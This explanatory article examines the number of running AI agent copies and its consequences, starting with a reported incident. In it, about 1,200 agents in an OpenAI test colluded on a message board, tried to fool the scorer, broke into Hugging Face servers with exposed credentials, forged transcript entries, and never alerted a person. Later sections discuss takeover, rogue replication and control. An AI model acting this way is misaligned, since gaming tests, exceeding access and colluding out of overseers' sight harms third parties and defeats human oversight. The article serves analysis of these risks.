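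Shared habits helped the main board to form. The agent that founded it didn't know that another group had started a board five hours earlier. OpenAI had wiped a still older board on 6 July, two days before, but this didn't remove the model's tendency to look for such a channel, which training had reinforced. Agents also seemed to understand messages too short for an outsider to follow, perhaps because the agents were copies working on similar tasks.

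The board's list of entries grew to 14 megabytes. One agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, reinvented mailboxes, and this time the idea spread.

The founder had little of its computing budget left, so it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed work on to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to the successor.

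Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and could have submitted the flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include. More copies added effort but did not correct the mistake.

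### Why so few agents defected

Under the cartel model, each agent would be expected to use the others' work while concentrating on its own task. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents shared findings that didn't help them, and some ran experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest.

This looks like a high *w*, but many volunteers had little to lose, which explains part of it. The agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Recruiters looked for poisoned agents and for ones whose budgets were nearly gone. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then decided its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Others seem to have made real sacrifices to help, and explicit trades of favours were rare.

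The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online. Early the next day, it first found a way into the company's systems, and the share of the board's agents taking part soon rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in total. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help their peers. Agents could have several motives, and the investigators did not check these labels carefully.

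The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The group was never fully under control. Agents could veto a plan or ask others to wait, but some agents ignored these requests, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began posting keys for signing messages so that others could verify the sender.

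It is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed. The investigators believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent could not have reached, partly because an agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run. But the group never found the general way of fooling the scorer that it wanted, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Two agents made the main breakthroughs in the attack, so it did not need all 700 agents that took part. A large group did make it more likely that some agent would find the credentials, and the board let hundreds of others use them.

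### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, along with instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

On 4 July, heavy use by agents took the package store offline. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of the response hadn't realized that agents were communicating through it.

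Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert, this one about activity inside its own systems, led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. On 20 July, nine days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

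As the theory of cartels predicts, the group became easier for outsiders to detect as it grew, because the agents' combined activity caused the outage. People saw the signs but misjudged them. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

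### From one agent to 1,200

The public did not learn the number of agents until six weeks after the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described "an autonomous AI agent system" and more than 17,000 recorded events. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its models, but Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), attributed it to only one. A week later, Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) referred to two autonomous agents, which it identified as GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model.

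OpenAI staff gave more detail at a security conference in early August. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the model had "spun out multiple iterations of itself", but still gave no figure. The totals of 1,200 and 700 came from the independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI's own reports that day described a collective of agents without giving its size.

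Much of the change came from counting agent sessions, of which there were 1,200, instead of models, of which there were two. A reader who heard in July that two agents had broken into Hugging Face could reasonably have pictured two programs, and would have had no reason to ask how they had organised themselves.

Even the figure of 1,200 counts only the agents that used one board during six days. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that researchers had found 10 more websites where agents had communicated, and that most had not been traced to a company. Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* describes a report that OpenAI had known for weeks about a similar incident of its own.

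### What the investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

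They couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the data the company gave them. Until the third visit they had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set had about 1,300. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in that set, but because of gaps in the transcripts, it covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

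Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They could also have misled the investigators on purpose, though nobody saw them do so.

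At least 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that the agents created while testing ways to disguise their actions. The false entries the investigators found were small and obvious, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since they rest on simple searches that the investigators could cross-check, but the findings about motives are much less certain.

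### Whether one of many copies would report a problem

Large conspiracies among people are risky partly because any member may reveal the plan. The hope with AI agents is that if each copy has even a small chance of alerting a person, a large enough group will almost certainly contain one that does.

None of the 1,200 agents is known to have tried to report their concerns to a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach a person. Some raised concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

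Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity unethical and left, and says that some took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. So the model could recognise that something was wrong and sometimes acted on it, but it didn't tell anyone.

If the agents had decided independently, the absence of reports would put a tight limit on how often they report. With a reporting rate of *p* per agent, the chance that none of 1,200 reports is (1 − *p*)^1,200. Setting that to 5% gives

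*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,200) ≈ 0.25%*

At any higher rate, the chance of at least one report would have been more than 95%. The limit for GPT-5.6 Sol alone is weaker, at about 2.4%, because the investigators' main set contained 122 of its transcripts.

The agents did not decide independently. Nearly all were copies of one model with similar instructions, and none had an obvious way to contact a person. They also read the same board, where they could see hundreds of others continuing the attack. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

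The 0.25% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often this model reported on this board in this week, though it is less exact because the agents influenced one another. As evidence about a different model or situation, the 1,200 agents are closer to a single observation than to 1,200 separate ones. If *q* is the chance that a new incident produces at least one report, one incident without a report shows only that *q* is probably below 95%.

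The same dependence between copies makes it less likely that one of many will turn whistleblower, just as shared gaps in knowledge limit what many attempts at one problem can achieve. Suppose that in 30% of situations each copy has a 1% chance of reporting, and that in the other 70% no copy ever reports, so the average rate is 0.3%. Adding copies beyond the first few hundred would then barely raise the chance of at least one report, which could never exceed 30%.

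| Copies | Chance of at least one report if copies are independent | Chance if they share a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 26% | 19% |
| 1,200 | 97% | 30% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 30% |

Larger groups could even make each copy less likely to report, if it takes the others' silence as a sign that reporting is unnecessary. If each copy's chance of reporting halves whenever the group doubles, adding copies doesn't change the expected number of reports. The incident provides only anecdotal evidence on this, because nobody has compared the same agents in groups of different sizes.

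A company could improve the odds that agents report wrongdoing by giving them a clear way to reach a person and training them to use it. To test this, it would need to stage wrongdoing in many unrelated situations instead of showing one situation to many copies. If no agent reported in any of 100 such situations, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of similar situations would produce a report. It couldn't conclude this from another 1,200 agents on the same board, because they would all be in one situation.

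## Dangers that depend on the number of copies

A limit of 100 agents might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since two agents made the main breakthroughs. Other dangers would hardly exist with only 100 copies. Tracing how the copies would cause a harm, and what would change if there were far fewer, shows whether the danger depends on their number.

### The argument from numbers

The best-known argument that AIs could be dangerous through numbers alone is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs with ordinary human abilities could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Earlier writers had mostly worried about a superintelligent system that could outwit everyone.

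The essay imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years*

The developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each with the amount of computation used in training. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more chips and learn to run more copies on each chip, until billions of copies were running.

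The premise about numbers has held up well. Li and Bye's estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models is close to Karnofsky's figure, years before the essay's date of 2036. But their estimate covers the whole world, while Karnofsky's copies all belong to one developer.

Even so, 300 million copies are not equivalent to 300 million people, because the copies share blind spots. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) makes this point about research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggesting that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. In a conflict, shared blind spots would also help the copies' opponents, because a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool many.

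The weakest premise is that all the copies act together against people. The essay assumes this and leaves the reasons for later. The agents on OpenAI's message board did cooperate in large numbers, but they were pursuing test scores, and some refused to take part. Critics also expect a balance of power, because many companies and governments will have their own AI. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if AIs everywhere joined forces against humans, since the outcome depends on the total on each side. That is true, but copies from rival developers would also have to coordinate. If half of them sided with people, adding more copies wouldn't favour either side.

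People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to get around this by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by faking useful work while using a company's servers for their own ends. A large population would find it harder to avoid a shutdown. By NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, 300 million agents would need about 5 gigawatts for their chips, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. That is too much to hide in a rented warehouse, so the copies would have to stay in known data centres, or most would have to stop running.

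Karnofsky doesn't think keeping the number of copies small would make the world safe. If people gave human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's chips, the rest would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some people and start earning money to rent more servers. The AI's escape would then produce the large population, so the first copy's skill at hacking would matter more than how many copies its developer had allowed.

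### Research by millions of copies

Even without hostile intent, a large population of AIs could be dangerous if it improved AI faster than people could adapt. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how AI systems could take over AI research and produce better systems, which would then do still more research. They estimate that one leading developer's chips could already support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models.

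One fear is that the resulting capabilities would arrive before society had prepared for them, and another is that people would lose track of the research. The second has begun to happen. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. A standard model from growth economics is

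*dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

where λ again describes how well extra researchers add up, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if *r* = λ ÷ β is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, with wide margins of error. Averaging the three sets of estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

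A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because duplicated work should push it below 1. With a λ of 0.6 and the same *r*, progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months. How much extra copies contribute therefore strongly affects the timing, even when it doesn't determine whether an explosion happens.

The formula also treats a large number of weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people must do the rest. Even with an unlimited number of copies, total research effort can't exceed what the people could manage alone, multiplied by

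*(1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))*

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited copies could multiply research effort by about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and by about 370 if it can do 90%. If tasks can't make up for one another at all (σ = 0), the limits are 2 and 10.

Wider ability isn't enough either, because it spreads the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli compares better efficiency to population growth among AI researchers, and finds that a lasting explosion needs both wider ability and better efficiency. Both improved fast enough in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases, which suggests that the amount of AI labour would run short before the range of tasks did.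 But "efficiency" here includes doing a task better at the same cost, so it measures the number of human-equivalent workers, not the number of running instances.

Other models give the number of copies a smaller role, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves it out altogether. In this model, humans do only the tasks that AI can't do and work more slowly than the AIs, so adding AI labour has no effect. The model still predicts automation because software keeps improving and AI becomes able to do more of the tasks.

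The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects an intelligence explosion to come mainly from better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), extra coding labour matters less and less as an AI company runs short of computing power for experiments. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also accounts for the time needed to train a new model with each improvement, which makes very fast explosions less likely. It estimates that AI progress is running at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027.

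It is still unclear how much experiments limit progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, gets opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the baseline version, researchers can largely substitute for computing power, so more AI labour could sustain an intelligence explosion. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so substitution is close to impossible and extra researchers may achieve little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that computing power for running AI loses value in research if it grows much faster than human labour.

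Trammell's objection applies even if AI can do everything. Some steps must follow others, and researchers have to divide up the work and combine their results, so there is a limit to how many can work usefully at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Better tools raise the limit, but finding them also takes research. If the limit rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, progress may speed up but not keep accelerating.

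A company with only a few copies would probably get a milder speed-up. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. By the same comparison, a few very fast copies could replace many slow ones. If the AI Futures Project is right about research taste, a company could also make up for having few copies with better judgement.

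### Copies outside their developer's control

A population of AI instances can grow outside its developer's control only if a copy of the weights gets out, through theft, open release or the AI's own actions. The copies then need chips and money, and enough time to multiply before they are shut down.

METR's 2024 analysis of this threat found no decisive barrier to rogue agents reaching a population equivalent to thousands or millions of people. In one example, agents capture 5% of the income from scams in which criminals impersonate a boss or supplier by email, and so make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR thought it would probably be impractical for authorities to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR nonetheless gave a specific test for this threat lower priority than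 tests of general autonomy.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute used RepliBench, a set of 20 families of tasks, to test the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the families when it had ten attempts. Models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

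Some of those obstacles have since become weaker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal operation that used bots and automated identity verification to open accounts on financial exchanges. It also describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, and scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens automatically. People designed these systems, but an AI that escaped could use the same methods.

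In the Hugging Face attack, agents ran code on other people's servers without anyone telling them to, but the model was still running on OpenAI's chips, so the company could stop them. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might create persistent networks outside an operator's infrastructure.

An agent can start down this path without wanting freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, and reports that METR found agents routinely trying to cheat on its hardest tests. More computing power is useful to an agent like that.

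Money would limit the size of a rogue population. If the copies rent their chips, then roughly

*number of copies = income ÷ cost of running one copy*

Suppose they make $200 million a year and spend it all on renting chips. They could rent about 5,700 GB300 chips at $4 an hour each. At 57.5 agents per chip, the benchmark figure for an open model, those chips would support about 330,000 agents. If they could get only older H200 chips, at $2 an hour and 1.4 agents each, the same money would support about 16,000 agents, roughly a twentieth as many.

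Reinvesting the money wouldn't make the population grow forever. In this example, a copy on a new chip costs about 7 cents an hour to run. Anyone else can run the same open model for about the same cost, so competition would push the price of a copy's honest work down towards 7 cents an hour, leaving little to pay for new copies. To keep growing, the rogue agents would need a better model than their competitors have, or income from crime. That income is limited too, because victims don't have more money when there are more scammers.

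The number of copies matters least just after an AI escapes, when there may be only one. That copy will remain a small problem if it can't earn money or hide, but if it can do both, it may multiply into a large population. The best time to stop it is before there are enough copies for anyone to notice.

### Criminals and states with many agents

People who misuse AI usually do so on the developer's servers, so the developer can see some of what they do. Anthropic's threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They used the Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one that involved copying a model's abilities. According to the report, one person directing agents can now carry out a large attack that used to need a team of specialists.

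A French-speaking activist tracked 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14 of them. Another attacker tried the same method on about 30 AI companies in four days. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. In China, a group that included two undergraduates used a lead agent to divide work among many sub-agents, and found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

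These attackers seem to have used a modest number of agents. The Chinese group's standing fleet for collecting documents had 13. The agents let the attackers handle many victims without hiring anyone, and a small number is enough for that.

More agents help an attacker most when time is short, and how many are useful depends on the number of targets and how quickly they fix the flaw. Suppose a newly discovered flaw affects 1,000 organisations, all of them take a week to fix it, and each break-in takes three hours. One agent working without pause could break into 56 of them in that week. About 18 agents could break into all 1,000, and adding more would only finish the job sooner.

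Agents also make smaller victims worth attacking. An attack with a 10% chance of yielding $5,000 brings in $500 on average. A criminal would lose money by paying a specialist $2,000 to carry it out, but could profit by spending $50 on computing power instead. Anthropic expects such savings to encourage more attacks with less human involvement, but also notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

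Producing more text helped propaganda much less. An advertising company in France used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, with more than 250 fake accounts commenting on them, but most of the articles drew little response from real readers. State media carried the propaganda that reached the widest audiences. Access to an audience seems to matter far more to an influence campaign than the number of agents writing for it.

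Attackers don't always pay for the computing power either. Several used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call a model. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed its traffic with the owners' own. An attacker with a stolen key can run as many agents as the victim's spending limit allows, until someone notices the charges.

An analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse found that skill at orchestration distinguished the most dangerous users more than technical skill did. Orchestration can mean running many agents in parallel, but a few well-directed agents could do more harm than a thousand duplicates.

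### Stolen weights

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't see how they use the model or ban their account. The number of copies then depends on the thief's chips. At the benchmark's 57.5 agents per chip, a criminal gang with one rack of 72 GB300 chips could run about 4,100 agents. With a server of eight H200s, the gang could run about 11.

A state that stole a model could run far more copies. The AI Futures Project thinks 12% is still a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. In January 2026 the world had 15 million H100-equivalents, and 12% of that is 1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If that estimate is right, a state with China's computing power could run about as many copies of a stolen model as the company that trained it, provided the state used all its chips for this.

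Security may not be good enough to rule this out. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges that Anthropic and OpenAI don't yet meet a standard that requires protection against leading criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, although it says they may protect the weights better than the rest of their systems.

The thief's supply of chips matters more for some purposes than for others. Rivaling the developer's research would take a huge number of copies, but a single copy may be enough to help someone make a biological weapon, if the model is capable enough and the thief has removed its safeguards. A limit on the developer's instances would not restrict the thief in either case, because the stolen copies run elsewhere.

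### Copies in place of people

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally normally needs help from soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. They worry most about AI systems loyal to one person, hidden loyalties that an insider builds into a model, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest systems.

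Needing many people to carry out a harmful plan is a safeguard, because any of them might refuse. If a plan needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, at least one almost certainly will. Replacing them with copies of one model removes this safeguard because the copies tend to make the same choice, which is also why adding copies does little to produce a whistleblower. Nearly all the copies will comply if whoever controls the training has made the model obedient in such situations, but the plan will lose most of its workforce at once if the developer has trained the model to refuse illegal orders.

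The number of copies matters more when a ruler uses AI to replace state employees than in most other threats, because there are so many people to replace. A government can't run its tax offices, surveillance and courts with a dozen agents, however capable they are. Soldiers and police are harder to replace, since a language model needs physical machines to guard a building. Chan and colleagues therefore treat the automation of key state functions as a longer-term possibility. They also see faster routes to power that need fewer copies, such as targeted persuasion of decision-makers or a sudden lead in cyber warfare.

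Trammell notes that human researchers can leave a company to start a competitor, while AI models presumably won't. Using AI workers would therefore remove another check on the company. Having workers who don't leave might speed up research, but it would also keep knowledge and influence inside the company. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. They expect one that also involved chip production and the wider economy to spread power across more countries and industries.

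### Where the number matters most

The number of copies matters most when the harm comes from the total amount of work they do. When one success is enough to cause the harm, extra copies only raise the chance of success, and a more capable copy can also raise it.

| Danger | What more copies add | What remains with few copies | What can matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs overpower humanity by numbers | Nearly everything in Karnofsky's main argument | A capable copy could escape and multiply | Whether the copies share a hostile goal |
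| AI research outpaces society | More research, up to a limit | A smaller speed-up, unless the copies are very fast or have excellent judgement | Research taste, computing power for experiments |
| Rogue replication | More income and more places to hide, but easier detection | The start of the problem | Ability to earn money and avoid shutdown |
| Criminal and state misuse | More victims at once | Serious attacks on chosen targets | Orchestration, access, speed of repairs |
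| Stolen weights | A rival workforce | Help with weapons, without safeguards | Capability, the thief's chips |
| Concentration of power | Replacements for more people | Persuasion, hacking and strategy | Whom the model obeys |

None of these sources gives a number of copies at which danger begins. Karnofsky uses 300 million to illustrate an argument, and his essay's alternative scenario starts with a single AI. METR uses "thousands or millions" to describe how large a rogue population might become. The only clear thresholds are in the models of AI research, and they concern rates. Progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1, whether the company starts with ten thousand copies or ten million.

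Trammell suggests a way to measure the number beyond which extra copies stop helping. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far that number rises.

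## Instance counts and the labour market

Copies that could replace a government's officials could also replace ordinary employees. An employer who wants a thousand more accountants has to find trained people and pay enough to attract them. Once an AI model can do the same work, the employer needs only chips and electricity. In economists' models of this change, wages depend on how many AI workers there are and which tasks they can do. US data already show a shortfall in office jobs, especially for young people, but nobody has linked the shortfall to the number of running instances.

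### Labour that can be copied

The supply of people with a particular skill grows slowly, because raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years and the world's population grows by roughly 1% a year. The number of AI chips can double in a year, as Epoch AI points out, and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A developer also pays to train a model only once, however many copies it runs.

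AI instances can switch occupations overnight, so the same chips could be used for accounting at the end of the month and for writing software the rest of the time. Small occupations are therefore vulnerable even while the total AI workforce is small. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers at OpenAI is less than 1% of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. But 1% of those 7 million could match an occupation of 70,000 people, if the models could do everything that occupation involves.

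Where AI does a task as well as a person, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the AI costs:

*highest wage for an hour's work = price of computing power × computing power needed to do that work*

The blogger caseymilkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an H100 chip can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, for about $6, on tasks that models can already do. That price limits what people can charge for the same work, and it would rise to $12 if chips cost twice as much to rent. So a shortage of chips protects wages by raising the price of AI labour above what the chips cost to make and run.

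### Wages in three economic models

The economist Robin Hanson built one of the first models of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In the model, computers raise wages when they get better at jobs they already do, because this makes the people doing the remaining jobs more valuable. They push wages down when they take over jobs and compete with the people who did them. At first the gains are larger and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, competition can outweigh the gains, and wages then fall as fast as computers get cheaper. The scarcity of human workers keeps wages up only in jobs where people still have an advantage, and in the model those jobs can run out.

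*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how quickly the tasks that only people can do might run out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh break work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need for each. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that keeps rising. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

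In this model people remain scarce, and earn more than a machine that does the same amount of work, as long as

*share of tasks AI can do < AI workers ÷ (AI workers + people)*

An AI worker here means enough computing power to do one person's work, though the original model counts all machines, not only AI. With three AI workers per person, people stay scarce until AI can do 75% of tasks. Above 75%, there are too few AI workers to do all the tasks AI can do, so people do some of those tasks too, for the same pay as the machines.

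The table applies the model's equations to AI workforces of three sizes, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. A wage of 1 is what people would earn without machines.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Wage with 1 AI worker per person | Wage with 3 per person | Wage with 9 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.44 | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
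| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding AI workers never lowers the wage in this model, and often raises it. The wage eventually falls because AI learns to do more kinds of task. More copies are therefore good for the average worker if they can't do anything new, though they may still hurt particular workers. When Korinek and Suh let people's skills differ, a shrinking group of superstars earned more and more while most workers' pay collapsed.

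Their scenarios differ mainly in how many very hard tasks there are. In the first, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, so some always remain, and wages rise forever. In two others, AI can do every task within 20 years or within five, and wages collapse even though output grows much faster. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

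Some tasks may also stay scarce because society chooses to reserve them for people, such as the work of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when AI can do everything.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and literature. Under these assumptions, AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

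This leftover work doesn't make people rich. If its pay rose above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, employers would automate it. Restrepo's long-run wage is therefore the limit given earlier, or less. If everyone had the same skills and AI did every kind of work, labour's share of national income would be

*people ÷ (people + AI workers)*

Three billion people would receive 99.8% of income if there were 7 million AI workers, and 10% if there were 27 billion. If the AI workforce kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would go from 7 million to more than 3 billion in four years, although growth that fast is unlikely to last.

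Wages don't have to fall when workers' share of income does. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI. This is because people could always ignore the computers and trade only with one another, so in competitive markets they can't, as a group, earn less than they would by doing that. But the argument holds only if they can still get the other inputs that production needs. If land or minerals are scarce, the AI workers' owners will bid for them too, and Korinek and Suh find that such shortages can lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages. Restrepo's main model has no scarce land or minerals, which makes its result on wages less reassuring.

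### What an hour of programming costs

The wage limit matters only if AI labour is cheap, as it was in 2025. Epoch AI considered a coding task that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on such a task, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million output tokens.

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At that price, a task that takes 100,000 to 1 million output tokens would cost $4 to $40.

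That leaves out the input, which can cost more than the output because an agent rereads its context at every step. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) priced ten days of coding sessions and found that rereading stored context made up 67% of the cost with the earlier Claude Fable 5. At that model's prices, the agent must have reread at least 100 tokens for every token it wrote. The price of rereading fell from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens with Fable 5.1. If it is also 25 cents for Fable 5.2, rereading at that ratio adds about $25 per million tokens of output.

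| | Cost of an hour-long coding task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, output only | $1–$10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, output only | $4–$40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, output and rereading | $6.50–$65 |
| Software engineer | $50–$100 |

The Fable figures assume that Fable produces as many tokens as GPT-5 did, so they may be too high. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer steps. A similar reduction in tokens would lower Fable's range to about $5 to $48.

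A company doesn't need the strongest model for a task that GPT-5 could do. By caseymilkweed's figures, the price of output at GPT-4's level fell from about $40 to 10 cents per million tokens in under two years. An hour of the same programming work has almost certainly become cheaper, even though the best model, which can do harder tasks, now costs more per token. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

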